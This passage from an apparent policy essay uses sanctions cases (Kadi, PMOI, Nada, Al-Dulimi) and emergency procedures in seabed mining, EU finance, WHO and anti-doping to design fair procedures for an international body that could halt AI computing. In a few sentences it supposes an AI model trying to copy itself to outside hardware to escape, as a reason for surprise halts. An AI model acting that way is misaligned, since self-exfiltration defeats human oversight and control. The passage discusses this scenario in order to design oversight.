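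The appeal led to the European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008), usually called *Kadi I*. The court said it was reviewing only the EU regulation, so the Security Council's resolution would still bind states under international law whatever the court decided. The UN Charter lets states choose how to carry out resolutions, and the court found nothing in it that exempted the implementing measures from review. The court added that no international agreement could override the fundamental rights on which the EU rests.

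The court then accepted that the EU did not have to warn Kadi or hear him before the first freeze. A warning would have given him time to move his money, so such a freeze must "take advantage of a surprise effect". A body with the power to halt AI computing could make the same argument about a developer who might copy a model to other hardware.

But the need for surprise ends once the assets are frozen. The European Court of Justice held that the authorities had to give Kadi their reasons when they listed him or "as swiftly as possible after that decision". He needed the reasons to defend himself and to decide whether a lawsuit was worthwhile, and judges needed them to check whether the listing was lawful. Security concerns could justify withholding some evidence from him, but courts could still review the measure.

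The EU had done none of this. Its regulation contained no procedure for disclosing evidence to listed people or hearing them, even after listing them. In almost seven years, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, had not shown Kadi any evidence, and it argued that the court could not examine any either. The court therefore found that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing and to effective judicial review.

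The court also found a violation of his right to property, although it did not object to the freeze in principle. The freeze was temporary, served an important purpose and allowed exemptions for food, rent, medicine and other basic expenses. It was unjustified in his case because he had no opportunity to answer.

The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The case against him might still prove sound, and he could have moved the money before the EU adopted a new regulation if the court had released it at once.

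Kadi had gone seven years without an explanation when the sanctions committee released a summary of its reasons on 21 October 2008. He replied on 10 November. On 28 November, 86 days after the judgment, the European Commission (the EU's executive) decided to keep him on the list.

A tribunal reviewing a halt could use the same remedy. If the halt body had failed to give reasons but the danger might be real, the tribunal could keep the computers off for a short, fixed period while the body corrected the mistake. Three months would usually be too long. At the invented cost of 1 billion dollars a day used earlier, 86 days would cost 86 billion dollars. A body that expects only an order to explain itself later also has less reason to explain itself on time. A treaty could deal with this by letting affected firms claim compensation for the extra days.

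### PMOI: a hearing before renewal

In *France v People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran*, decided on 21 December 2011, the European Court of Justice considered decisions to keep a freeze in place. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an Iranian opposition group, was on a separate EU terrorism list. The EU chose the names on that list itself and had to review them at least every six months.

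The EU had listed the PMOI in 2002 on the basis of a British ban. In 2007 a British tribunal ordered the government to lift the ban and called one of the minister's conclusions about the group "perverse". The Court of Appeal refused to let the government appeal on 7 May 2008, and the ban ended on 24 June. Meanwhile, France had sent the EU Council information about a criminal investigation in Paris. The Council used this information to renew the listing on 15 July. The PMOI learned of the information only from the letter announcing the decision.

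The court ruled that the Council should have disclosed the new evidence and heard the PMOI before renewing the freeze. The group's assets had already been frozen for six years, so surprise was no longer necessary. A prior hearing would have let the group correct mistakes and supply relevant facts in time to affect the decision.

France argued that the Council had to act quickly because the British ban no longer supported the listing and the freeze might have lapsed. The court replied that the previous EU decision remained in force until someone withdrew or annulled it. The Council had received the French material five weeks before it renewed the listing and had not shown that it could not consult the PMOI in that time.

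Under the same rule, a halt body would have to hold its hearing while the first order was still in force. But the reply to France might not apply if that order had an expiry clause. An order that expired after 14 days would end even if the hearing had not finished. The body would therefore have to send its evidence to the affected firm within the first few days. The treaty could allow one short extension to finish a hearing already under way, but it would need a strict limit to prevent the body from extending every halt.

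Under the reasoning in the PMOI ruling, a halt body also could not avoid a prior hearing just by finding new grounds to keep the same data centre closed. The Council had changed the basis for the PMOI's listing from the British ban to a French investigation, but the court still treated the decision as a renewal rather than a first listing because the group had been on the list throughout. If the halt body let the data centre restart, though, it could argue that a second halt required surprise again.

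### Kadi II: how much evidence a court needs

Kadi also challenged the Commission's decision to keep him on the list. The Commission's only evidence was the UN committee's summary. The lower court annulled the decision in 2010, and the Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed. The committee removed Kadi from the UN list in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him, but the appeal continued.

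In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the European Court of Justice upheld the annulment for a different reason. The lower court had faulted the Commission for not disclosing the evidence behind the summary, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not disclose evidence it did not have. If a listed person sues, however, the authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove his innocence. The authorities need not produce all their evidence, and one reason is enough if it is specific, supported and serious enough to justify the listing. Without such a reason, the court must annul the decision.

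The summary gave five reasons for listing Kadi. One was an allegation that his Albanian companies had passed money to extremists, which the court found too vague because it did not identify the companies, the dates or the recipients. The other four were specific enough for him to answer, and he answered them in detail. One alleged that a charity he had helped to found joined al-Qaeda in June 2001, and he produced documents to support his claim that it had closed by 1998. The Commission had no evidence for the allegation, and the other reasons failed as well.

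One of those reasons was that in 1992 Kadi had hired a man with alleged links to bin Laden. The European Court of Justice thought this might have been enough to justify listing him in 2002 but was not enough to keep him listed in 2008. An authority therefore needs better evidence the longer it keeps an emergency measure in force. This requirement would suit a compute halt, because the body that ordered the halt can study the model during the shutdown and should be able to say more about the danger than on the first day.

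*Kadi II* also sets out how courts should handle closed evidence:

1. The authorities can't use secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the court.
2. The court decides whether security really requires them to withhold it from the listed person.
3. If security does not require this and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the court decides the case without it.
4. If secrecy is justified, the court can consider a substitute, such as a summary of the evidence. It must also decide whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not respond to it.

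A halt body could follow the same steps. If a model had tried to copy itself to outside computers, the body could tell the developer which model did so, when, and during which test, without explaining how the model had tried to escape. The developer could then check its own records. A summary that referred only to "dangerous capabilities" would be as useless as the allegation about the Albanian companies.

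The last step partly answers Dyzenhaus's worry about hearings in which nobody can contest the real case, because a judge can give less weight to evidence that only one side has seen. Doing this well would be difficult in a dispute about AI, since the judge would need to understand the evidence well enough to imagine what the developer might have said about it. The tribunal would probably need its own engineers with security clearance.

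*The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a commentary on the specialist website European Sanctions, calls the detailed review of the facts perhaps the most far-reaching part of the ruling. It suggests that the court may have gone further than the lower court towards reviewing the basis of the UN's decision. If a halt body sent national regulators only a short summary, they could lose in court even when the body held strong evidence. The treaty would have to require the body to share that evidence with the judges.

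The standard still allows authorities to act early. The court let them list people suspected of involvement in terrorism, as long as evidence supported the suspicion. By analogy, a halt body would need to establish the facts behind its suspicion that a model was about to cause a disaster, but it would not have to prove that the disaster was about to happen.

### Nada and Al-Dulimi: the European Court of Human Rights

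Switzerland is not in the EU, so people it sanctioned went to the European Court of Human Rights instead. *Nada v Switzerland* (2012) concerned an elderly man living in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. UN sanctions required states to keep listed people out, so he could not legally leave the enclave, even for the rest of Italy.

Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of Nada in May 2005 after finding the suspicions unfounded. The Swiss government did not dispute an allegation that it told the sanctions committee of this only in September 2009. The committee removed him from the list that year.

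The court accepted that the threat of terrorism was especially serious when the Security Council adopted the sanctions. But it required a convincing justification for keeping them in place for years. It ruled that Switzerland should have tried harder to adapt the ban to Nada's age, health and unusual address. It also found that he had no effective remedy, because the Swiss courts had refused to consider whether the sanctions violated his rights.

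The British, French and Swiss governments argued that Switzerland had no choice about how to apply the ban. The court found that Switzerland's latitude was "admittedly limited but nevertheless real". Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012), three judges who agreed with the result in *Case of Nada v. Switzerland*, had "considerable doubts" about that finding. Their doubts seem reasonable, since the resolution expressly required states to keep listed people out. The court also cited a motion in the Swiss parliament to stop applying such sanctions unconditionally, but such a motion does not give a state discretion under a binding order.

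The same court went further in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a senior official of Saddam Hussein's government, and in 2006 Switzerland ordered his assets confiscated. Switzerland's highest court checked only that his name was on the list and that the assets belonged to him.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that this was not enough. Unless a Security Council resolution clearly excludes judicial supervision, states must read it as allowing their courts to check that a listing is not arbitrary. The courts must be able to obtain sufficiently precise information, confidentially if necessary. If they cannot, especially for a long time, that strongly suggests the measure is arbitrary. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice described the judgment as final in *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi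 case* (2016).

This test is less demanding than the one in *Kadi II*, which requires a solid factual basis. The majority limited it to arbitrariness to balance human rights against international security. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque and three colleagues agreed that Switzerland had violated Al-Dulimi's right to a court, but objected that some in the majority had read into the resolution "much more than it warranted or even permitted". They thought the two obligations did conflict, and that the court should have said so and resolved the conflict.

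A halt treaty that did not mention courts would probably face the *Al-Dulimi* test in Europe. A treaty that expressly barred judicial review would create the open conflict that Pinto de Albuquerque described, and *Kadi I* suggests that EU judges would still review the measures implementing a halt. A halt body would also have a weaker legal position than the Security Council, because the priority that the UN Charter gives to its own obligations would not extend to a separate AI treaty unless the Security Council ordered states to comply with the halt.

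All these cases depended on a local authority having carried out the sanctions. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to review actions that it attributed directly to the UN, and *Kadi I* distinguished those cases because the EU had adopted the regulation itself. A halt to AI computing would resemble *Kadi* if national regulators enforced it, but not if it worked by withholding Buterin's weekly signatures.

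### The Ombudsperson and the Focal Point

In December 2006, while these cases were under way, the Security Council created the Focal Point, an office where listed people could apply for removal without going through a government. Applicants still could not appear before the committee, which did not have to show them its evidence or give reasons for a refusal.

In December 2009, fifteen months after *Kadi I*, the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson for people and organisations on the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson first collects information from governments, normally for four months, and then holds a dialogue with the applicant, normally for two months. The Ombudsperson may extend each stage by up to two months. The committee then receives a detailed report.

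The Security Council strengthened the process in 2011. Before then, a single committee member could block a removal. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them or one of them refers the case to the Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

Even without extensions, the two stages and the 60-day period take about eight months. That may be tolerable for someone who has been on the list for years, but a compute halt could do most of its damage in that time.

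UN reports give the cumulative results of cases that went through the whole process (United Nations 2018, 2021, 2024).

| Report | Cases decided | Removals granted | Removals refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77 percent |
| 2021 | 88 | 65 | 23 | 74 percent |
| 2024 | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70 percent |

The success rate for new decisions fell further than the cumulative share. Between the 2018 and 2024 reports, the process produced 14 removals and 14 refusals, a success rate of 50%. The weakest listings may have come up for review first, or the reviewers may have become stricter, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

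These figures also do not mean that 70 percent of the listings were mistakes. People with strong cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has cut ties with al-Qaeda can succeed even if the original decision was correct. Still, 66 individuals and 28 organisations had come off the list through this process by the 2024 report, so a review that can only make recommendations has made a real difference, at least when those recommendations take effect by default.

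The list is still in use. The committee added a name in March 2026, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2026), a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. A UN notice reposted by Bahamas Customs records another removal through the Ombudsperson in June 2025.

The Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. People on the Security Council's other lists, including those for Iraq, North Korea and the Taliban, must use the Focal Point. In *Al-Dulimi*, the Swiss government conceded that the Focal Point did not provide satisfactory protection. A 2024 reform let the Focal Point gather information and communicate with applicants more fully instead of mainly passing on their requests. The sanctions committees still make the decisions.

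Kadi argued that even the Ombudsperson was inadequate. Applicants could not see the full evidence or address the committee, and often did not know which state had proposed their names. The European Court of Justice agreed in *Kadi II* that the UN's improvements did not amount to effective judicial protection. It said the essence of such protection is that a court can declare a listing unlawful and annul it retroactively. An international body with the power to halt AI computing would probably need a tribunal with binding powers for European courts to accept its review process.

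### Whether the courts endangered the sanctions or improved them

Governments had a serious reason to oppose these lawsuits. Sanctions against a terrorist network depend on every state applying them, since money can move to wherever the rules are weakest. If European judges could refuse to apply a Security Council decision, courts elsewhere could do the same, perhaps with less concern for human rights. The Swiss motion to end unconditional application of the sanctions shows that this worry was realistic.

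The main reply is that the courts forced the Security Council to improve a system that was treating people unfairly. The dates partly support this. The Council created the Ombudsperson after *Kadi I*, but it had already created the Focal Point in 2006 and, in June 2008, required the committee to publish summaries of its reasons. The judgment could not have caused those earlier changes, although Kadi's lawsuit had been pending since 2001. Switzerland and other states had also campaigned for reform, as the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged in *Nada*.

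The courts were therefore one of several causes, and probably an important one. After *Kadi I*, EU governments risked having to choose between obeying their own judges and the Security Council, which gave them a strong reason to seek better procedures at the UN. The sanctions survived, and the court limited the immediate risk by leaving Kadi's freeze in place for three months.

A court ruling could do more damage to a compute halt than to United Nations sanctions. If a court releases one man's money, the other freezes can still work. But if the model in one data centre was the reason for a halt, a court that let that data centre restart could bring back the whole danger. A halt body therefore has a better argument than the Security Council for asking national courts to hold back. It also has a greater need for a tribunal that national courts can trust, because it can't rely on them to hold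 back without one.

### The limits of the comparison

The rulings apply most directly to a targeted halt. A firm whose data centre has been closed is in much the same position as Kadi, because it has lost the use of its property over allegations it may be able to disprove. It can fairly demand reasons soon after the closure and a hearing before any renewal.

Most of the people harmed by a general halt would not be accused of anything. A hospital that lost its AI software would have to argue that the halt was disproportionate. *Kadi I* is less useful for that argument, because the court noted that an important enough purpose can justify substantial losses even for businesses with no responsibility for the problem.

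The surprise argument is also weaker for hospitals and banks, which could use a day's warning to arrange alternatives and few of which would have anything to hide. But a public warning would also reach the developer of the dangerous model, so the halt body could not safely warn these users just before a halt. It would have to prepare them in advance, for example by requiring them to keep backup systems.

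The courts also relied on the fact that a freeze is temporary. The money normally still exists when the freeze ends, although the court in *Kadi II* recognised that years of sanctions can disrupt a person's work and family life and damage their reputation. After a computing halt, the chips would still exist, but a company might have permanently lost customers to a competitor, and patients might have died because hospital systems failed. A tribunal could award compensation for some of the financial losses, but it could not reverse the other losses.

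Wrongly ending a halt could be just as irreversible. In *Kadi I*, the judges could keep Kadi's assets frozen for three more months without much additional harm, and they did not have to decide whether he was dangerous. A tribunal reviewing a general halt might have no safe way to wait, because people could die while the computers stayed off, and switching them on could release the model.

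## International bodies that act first and hear objections later

Kadi waited almost seven years for a court to rule that he should have had a hearing. Some international bodies have rules that let them act within hours or days and deal with objections soon afterwards. Four of them, covering seabed mining, financial markets, disease and doping in sport, have public rules and records that a future body with the power to halt AI computing could learn from.

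### Seabed mining: a power to suspend operations

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It can order a company to stop work, which is the closest any of the four bodies comes to a targeted halt. This power comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 162, in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4*, lets the Authority's Council of 36 states issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". Under Article 165, a commission of legal and technical experts can recommend an order, and the Council must then give the matter priority.

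Under the original treaty, three-quarters of the Council members voting could issue an order, but it lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it without any formal objection. A single member could therefore have ended a suspension after a month by objecting, which is even stricter than Ackerman's rising majorities. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* replaced these voting rules and cancelled the paragraph containing the 30-day limit. It set no new limit, so a Council order now seems to have no expiry date.

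An order now needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and the Council must try to reach consensus before it votes. A majority within any of four groups of states can also block an order. One group consists of four of the eight countries with the largest investments in seabed mining, so three of those four can prevent the Council from suspending a mine. Countries with many data centres would probably demand similar protection before they joined a body that could halt AI computing.

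The Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority can act before the Authority's Council does, because the Council's 36 governments are unlikely to agree within hours. Under Regulation 33 of the Authority's 2013 rules, a company exploring for nodules, the potato-sized lumps of metal ore on the seabed, must promptly report any incident that threatens serious harm. The Secretary-General must then notify the company and its sponsoring state in writing, report to the Council and all member states, and take whatever temporary measures are "practical and reasonable".

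These measures last no longer than 90 days, "or until the Council decides" what to do. It is unclear from this wording what happens if the Council has not decided by day 90. The Council met in March and July in 2026, so the question could have arisen after any incident in August, unless states called a special session. A halt treaty would need to settle this, because people could otherwise disagree about whether the computers were allowed to run.

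Regulation 33 does not give the company a right to a hearing at any stage. The Council must take account of any information the company provides, but it does not have to ask for any or explain its order. Other parts of the same rules give companies more protection. Before the Council withdraws a company's priority claim to mine an area, it must give reasons and hear the company, and the withdrawal cannot take effect until the company has had a chance to go to court. If a coastal state complains that a company is endangering its waters, the company can examine the evidence and reply. Since the drafters included a right to be heard in these rules, they may have left it out of the emergency rule on purpose. The need for speed could explain the lack of a hearing before the order, but not the lack of one afterwards.

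Before a company tests its mining equipment, it must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly. This rule would transfer well to AI. A halt body could require data-centre owners to show, before they switch on new hardware, that they can shut it down quickly without cutting off hospitals that depend on it.

### How the Authority has used its emergency powers

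The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order. It has had few occasions to, since companies have only explored the seabed and tested equipment. IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) calls deep-sea mining "an activity never undertaken before". In July 2026, states had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

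In October 2022, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, was testing a nodule-collecting machine when 48 to 72 cubic metres of muddy seawater spilled from its ship. NORI told the Authority 16 days later (Hebden, 2023, *Seabed watchdog accuses deep-sea miner of ignoring risk procedures after spill*). The Authority's staff judged that the spill posed no risk of harm, but if it had been dangerous, a power to act immediately would have been of little use, because the Authority depended on the company to report it. A halt body that relied on AI developers to report their own accidents would have the same problem.

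In November 2023, the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) used Regulation 33 against protesters. Greenpeace activists had boarded a ship that NORI was using for research. The ISA's *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures* (2023) announced that everyone except the crew should stay at least 500 metres from the ship. Regulation 33 is meant for environmental harm caused by mining companies, so applying it to a protest against a mining company was questionable.

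It also had little legal force. NORI asked a Dutch court to impose the 500-metre zone, since the Greenpeace ship sailed under the Dutch flag. The court refused, and Greenpeace reports that the judge called the Secretary-General's demand "not an enforceable measure". The court did order the activists off NORI's ship, according to Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting*. The International Seabed Authority records that the Secretary-General had meanwhile contacted the Dutch government three times in four days and received a formal reply on 15 December, 17 days after the first message. An order to halt AI computing might be issued in an hour but take several weeks to enforce if it depended on national governments.

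### What the Seabed Disputes Chamber can review

A mining company can challenge the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under Article 189 of the convention, the chamber has no jurisdiction over the Authority's use of its discretionary powers, and it may not replace the Authority's judgment with its own or declare the Authority's rules invalid. It can decide whether the Authority breached a contract or the convention when applying its rules to a particular company, and whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers. It can also award damages.

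The chamber had never heard a dispute of this kind until 2026. The Metals Company had been seeking permits from a United States agency to mine areas where its subsidiary NORI held contracts with the Authority. In March 2026 the Authority sent NORI three questions about whether it was acting outside the treaty. NORI asked about their legal basis and the procedure the Authority would follow. The chair of the Authority's expert commission replied that the commission was not in session and that she could not answer on its behalf. NORI sued on 5 June.

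In *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the Authority argued that Article 189 protected its decision about whom to question. The tribunal's chamber agreed that it could not judge the merits of that decision, but ruled that the Authority's legal duty to follow due process is separate from its discretion. It ordered the Authority to explain its procedure and its questions, and to give NORI a reasonable time to answer. It did not suspend the inquiry. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, interprets the result as leaving supervision with the Authority while opening its procedures to scrutiny. The order is provisional, and the chamber has not yet decided the case.

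A similar division of labour could suit a halt body. Its tribunal could check whether a developer had received the evidence and a chance to reply, and would not have to decide how dangerous the model was. That would be faster than a full review but weaker than the standard in *Kadi II*, where judges examined whether the facts supported the listing.

The chamber also said that a lost chance to take part in a decision "cannot ordinarily be remedied ex post facto" (afterwards). This would generally rule out acting first and hearing objections later, but the word "ordinarily" leaves room for an exception in emergencies, and the Authority's inquiry was not an emergency. The chamber also relied on the Council's instruction that the inquiry should follow "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage". Regulation 33 contains no such promise, so a company whose work the Authority had suspended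 might have a weaker case than NORI.

The chamber took 43 days from the lawsuit to the order, and an interim instruction meant to preserve the status quo nearly let NORI's contract expire. On 29 June the chamber's president told both sides not to do anything that might undermine a later ruling. The Authority took this so broadly that it advised its commission to stop work on extending the contract, which would have expired on 22 July. The commission resumed about a week later, and the Council granted the extension on 20 July. Similarly, if a tribunal told everyone to wait while it considered a case about a halt with an expiry clause, the halt could lapse before the responsible body's members had voted on a renewal.

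### Financial markets: a day's notice to regulators

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Regulators worry that short selling can make a market panic worse. Article 28 of the European Union's 2012 regulation on short selling therefore gives the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency powers to ban or restrict short selling across the EU, or to make short sellers disclose their positions.

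ESMA may act only if a threat to the proper working of financial markets or the stability of the financial system has effects across borders and national regulators have failed to deal with it adequately. A halt body could adopt the last condition, leaving a dangerous model to its host country's government at first and stepping in if that government did nothing.

A board whose voting members head the national regulators makes the decision. ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. It must also tell the national regulators concerned at least 24 hours before a measure takes effect, or less in exceptional circumstances. ESMA then publishes a notice of the measure on its website, with its reasons and supporting evidence. The measure can take effect as soon as the notice appears.

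Public authorities get early notice of a ban on short selling. Short sellers get no warning, because many would rush to sell before the ban began, and they have no right to a hearing beforehand. A body with the power to halt AI computing could likewise tell governments a day before it told the developer. This would work less well if a government owned the data centre or was determined to protect the company that did.

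Any measure expires after three months unless ESMA renews it, and a renewal requires fresh consultation, notice and published reasons. People whom a decision affects directly and individually can appeal to a board independent of ESMA and then to the EU courts. An ordinary investor might struggle to meet that test because a market-wide ban affects everyone in the same way. Customers of a data centre could have the same difficulty challenging a general halt.

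The United Kingdom, then an EU member, asked the European Court of Justice to strike down Article 28. It argued that the EU had given ESMA too much discretion and that the treaties did not allow an agency to take such decisions. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, an adviser to the court, thought that Article 28 had the wrong legal basis. The court rejected the challenge in January 2014, in Case C-270/12. It found that the law defined ESMA's powers precisely and that courts could review their use. It also said that ESMA's discretion was limited because the agency had a duty to consult and its measures were temporary. Procedural rules thus helped the power survive a legal challenge, which gives a body that can halt AI computing a practical reason to accept them.

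ESMA first used Article 28 on 16 March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Investors already had to tell national regulators about short positions worth at least 0.2 percent of a company's shares, and ESMA lowered that threshold to 0.1 percent without banning any short selling. It renewed the measure three times and let it expire in March 2021. Six countries banned or restricted short selling that spring, but under their own regulators' powers. The court's ruling therefore concerned a power that ESMA had not yet used, and the 2020 measure was too mild to test it.

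### Health emergencies: a hearing that cannot cause delay

In an epidemic, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend measures, but the organization cannot order states to follow them. A declaration can still do great economic damage to the country where the outbreak began, so that country has procedural rights under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state.

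The Director-General first consults the affected country. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the Director-General must ask a committee of experts for advice. The committee should include at least one expert whom the affected country has nominated. The Director-General must tell the country when the committee will meet and what it will discuss, and must invite the country to present its views. But under Article 49, the country may not ask the committee to postpone the meeting to give the country time to prepare.

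This rule gives the country a prior hearing without letting it delay the decision. It would suit a halt that could wait a few hours. The halt body could invite the developer and its government to a video call that evening and decide at midnight even if they had not joined. A developer with one evening to prepare would probably make a poor case, so it would still need a later hearing. Article 49 gives the affected country something similar, since the country can propose that the Director-General end the emergency and can put its case to the committee.

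The procedure can be very fast. The committee on swine flu first met on 25 April 2009, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. But experts can disagree, and a rule against postponement cannot prevent the delay this causes. The committee on Covid-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020, heard from Chinese officials and could not agree, so the Director-General did not declare an emergency until a week later, after a second meeting. An independent panel that investigated the response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

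The World Health Organization's emergency committee only advises the Director-General. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and the Director-General declared one anyway. No court or tribunal can overturn such a declaration. A body with the power to halt AI computing could also avoid deadlock by letting one person decide, but it would then need stronger protection against that person's mistakes.

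The organization's recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, but the declaration itself has no expiry date. Under the regulations, recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet the organization declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations in 2025. There may be good medical reasons for this, since polio has not disappeared. But the organization itself decides whether to renew its recommendations, which Rossiter's conditions for emergency rule would forbid.

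The Director-General had declared eight emergencies by the end of 2024. The one over swine flu caused the most serious argument about procedure. The organization kept the names of nearly all the committee's members secret until August 2010, when the pandemic was over. It said it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. But governments had spent heavily on vaccines and drugs, and critics suspected that the industry had influenced the advice. The published list included several members who had declared links to drug companies or funding from them. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

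The organization began naming its committee members during later emergencies. Amendments to the regulations, which took effect in September 2025 for the states that accepted them, now require the Director-General to give member states the committee's composition and views, along with the evidence supporting any recommendations. A halt body's advisers could face even stronger pressure from AI companies and governments, which might justify hiding their names until they had voted. The swine flu dispute suggests that hiding the names any longer would make people distrust even honest advice.

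### Sport: a suspension, two hearings and a wrong result

Anti-doping agencies routinely suspend athletes before a full hearing. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a positive test for many of the most serious drugs leads to an automatic provisional suspension. The agency must offer the athlete a hearing before the suspension or soon after it. The suspension has no fixed expiry date and normally lasts until the case is over.

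Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater, was 15 when she gave a urine sample on 25 December 2021. A laboratory in Stockholm took more than six weeks to report that it contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. By then she had helped Russia's skaters finish first in the team event at the Winter Olympics in Beijing, and her individual event was a week away.

The case then moved quickly:

- On 8 February 2022 the Russian anti-doping agency suspended her.
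- On 9 February its disciplinary committee held a hearing and lifted the suspension.
- On 13 February, after appeals by the International Olympic Committee, the World Anti-Doping Agency and the skating federation, three arbitrators held a hearing that lasted into the night.
- On 14 February they ruled that she could compete.
- On 17 February they published their full reasons.

The arbitrators belonged to a temporary branch that the Court of Arbitration for Sport sets up at each Olympics to decide disputes within about a day. They gave weight to Valieva's age, because the code treats athletes under 16 more leniently in other respects. They also thought that barring her would do her irreparable harm if she later proved innocent, and that she was not to blame for the late test result.

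In January 2024 another panel of the same court found that she had broken the rules and had not shown that it was unintentional. It banned her for four years from the day of the test and cancelled her results from that day on. The Russian team lost its first place to the United States. The final ruling came almost two years after the first, which had taken the arbitrators only a few days.

The 2022 ruling produced the wrong result, because it let an athlete compete when, as it turned out, she should have been banned. This does not prove that the arbitrators reasoned badly. They had to decide whether she could skate that week, not whether she was guilty, and they had little evidence about how the drug had entered her body. The later panel heard several days of testimony. A fast tribunal for AI would be in the same position as the arbitrators. It could decide whether a halt should continue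 for now, but it should not present that decision as a finding that the model was safe or dangerous.

The Olympic organisers limited the harm from a possible mistake. They postponed the medal ceremony for the team event and said they would hold none for the individual event if Valieva finished in the top three. She came fourth. The American skaters asked the arbitrators to let them have their medals before the Games ended, and lost. They received gold medals in August 2024. A tribunal that was unsure about a halted model could also look for a partial measure, such as letting a data centre restart its ordinary services but keeping the suspect model switched off, provided that inspectors could check this.

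The laboratory's delay caused more trouble than the speed of the hearings. If it had reported the result in early January, the parties could have gathered evidence for a month before the Games. Similarly, a body with the power to halt AI computing would have more time for a fair hearing if it invested in monitoring that detects dangers early.

### Comparing the four procedures

| | Seabed mining | EU short selling | Health emergencies | Doping in sport |
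|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary-General first, then a Council of 36 states | Board of national regulators | Director-General, on expert advice | Anti-doping agency |
| Speed | Immediate temporary measures; no deadline for the Council | Normally 24 hours after telling national regulators | Same day in 2009 | About a day after the test result in Valieva's case |
| Notice and reasons | Written notice of the incident; no stated duty to give reasons | Public notice with reasons and evidence | Declaration sent to states with the committee's views and, since 2025, its members and evidence | Written notice and a reasoned decision |
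| Who is heard | Nobody by right | Only public authorities | The affected country, before the decision | The athlete, before or soon after |
| Expiry | 90 days for temporary measures; apparently none for Council orders | Three months unless renewed | Three months for recommendations; none for the declaration | None fixed |
| Outside review | Seabed Disputes Chamber, but not of discretionary choices | Appeal board and EU courts | None | Court of Arbitration for Sport |
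| Use | Temporary measures in 2023; apparently no Council order | One disclosure measure, renewed three times; no ban | Eight declarations by the end of 2024 | Routine |

Three of the four bodies use a limit of about three months, but that would be long for a compute halt. In the earlier invented example, where correcting a mistake took 90 days, acting without a hearing was justified only if the possible harm exceeded about 20 trillion dollars. Valieva had two hearings and a ruling within six days of her suspension. If a halt tribunal worked at that pace, the threshold would fall to about 1.35 trillion dollars. At the sanctions Ombudsperson's eight months, it would exceed 50 trillion.

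A halt body could combine the best parts of these procedures. It could give governments a day's notice, hold a short prior hearing that nobody could postpone, publish its reasons when the halt began, and hold another hearing within a week. Each step already exists somewhere, so a halt body could not easily claim that an emergency makes all of them impossible. But no existing body follows all of them, and each extra step would take staff away from dealing with the danger.

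The four records provide much less evidence about whether a halt would work. The Seabed Authority has apparently never suspended a mine, and ESMA has never banned short selling. The World Health Organization acts more often, but only gives advice. Sports bodies often impose binding suspensions, but on individuals. None of the four has shut down an industry, so nobody knows whether governments and companies would obey, or how long the procedures would last if they resisted.

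Consent also makes a body's orders easier to enforce. Athletes accept the anti-doping rules in order to compete, and mining companies accept the Authority's control in their contracts. Greenpeace had made no such agreement, and the Secretary-General could not make it obey. A halt body would be stronger if companies had to accept its orders and its tribunal before they could buy large numbers of AI chips. This requirement would still not cover states that refused to join or hardware that companies already owned.

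Mistakes are also easier to discover in sport. Valieva's test result stayed on file, and the later panel could examine her explanation at length. If a body halts an AI model and no disaster follows, people will disagree about whether the halt prevented one. Engineers could test the model during the halt, but they might not be able to reproduce the conditions that caused the alarm. The body could therefore hold many prompt hearings without learning how often its first decisions were right.

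## How the United States restricted an AI company in 2026 and what courts said

None of the emergency bodies described so far has acted against an AI system. The United States government restricted an AI company twice in 2026, both times Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February and March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two most capable models.

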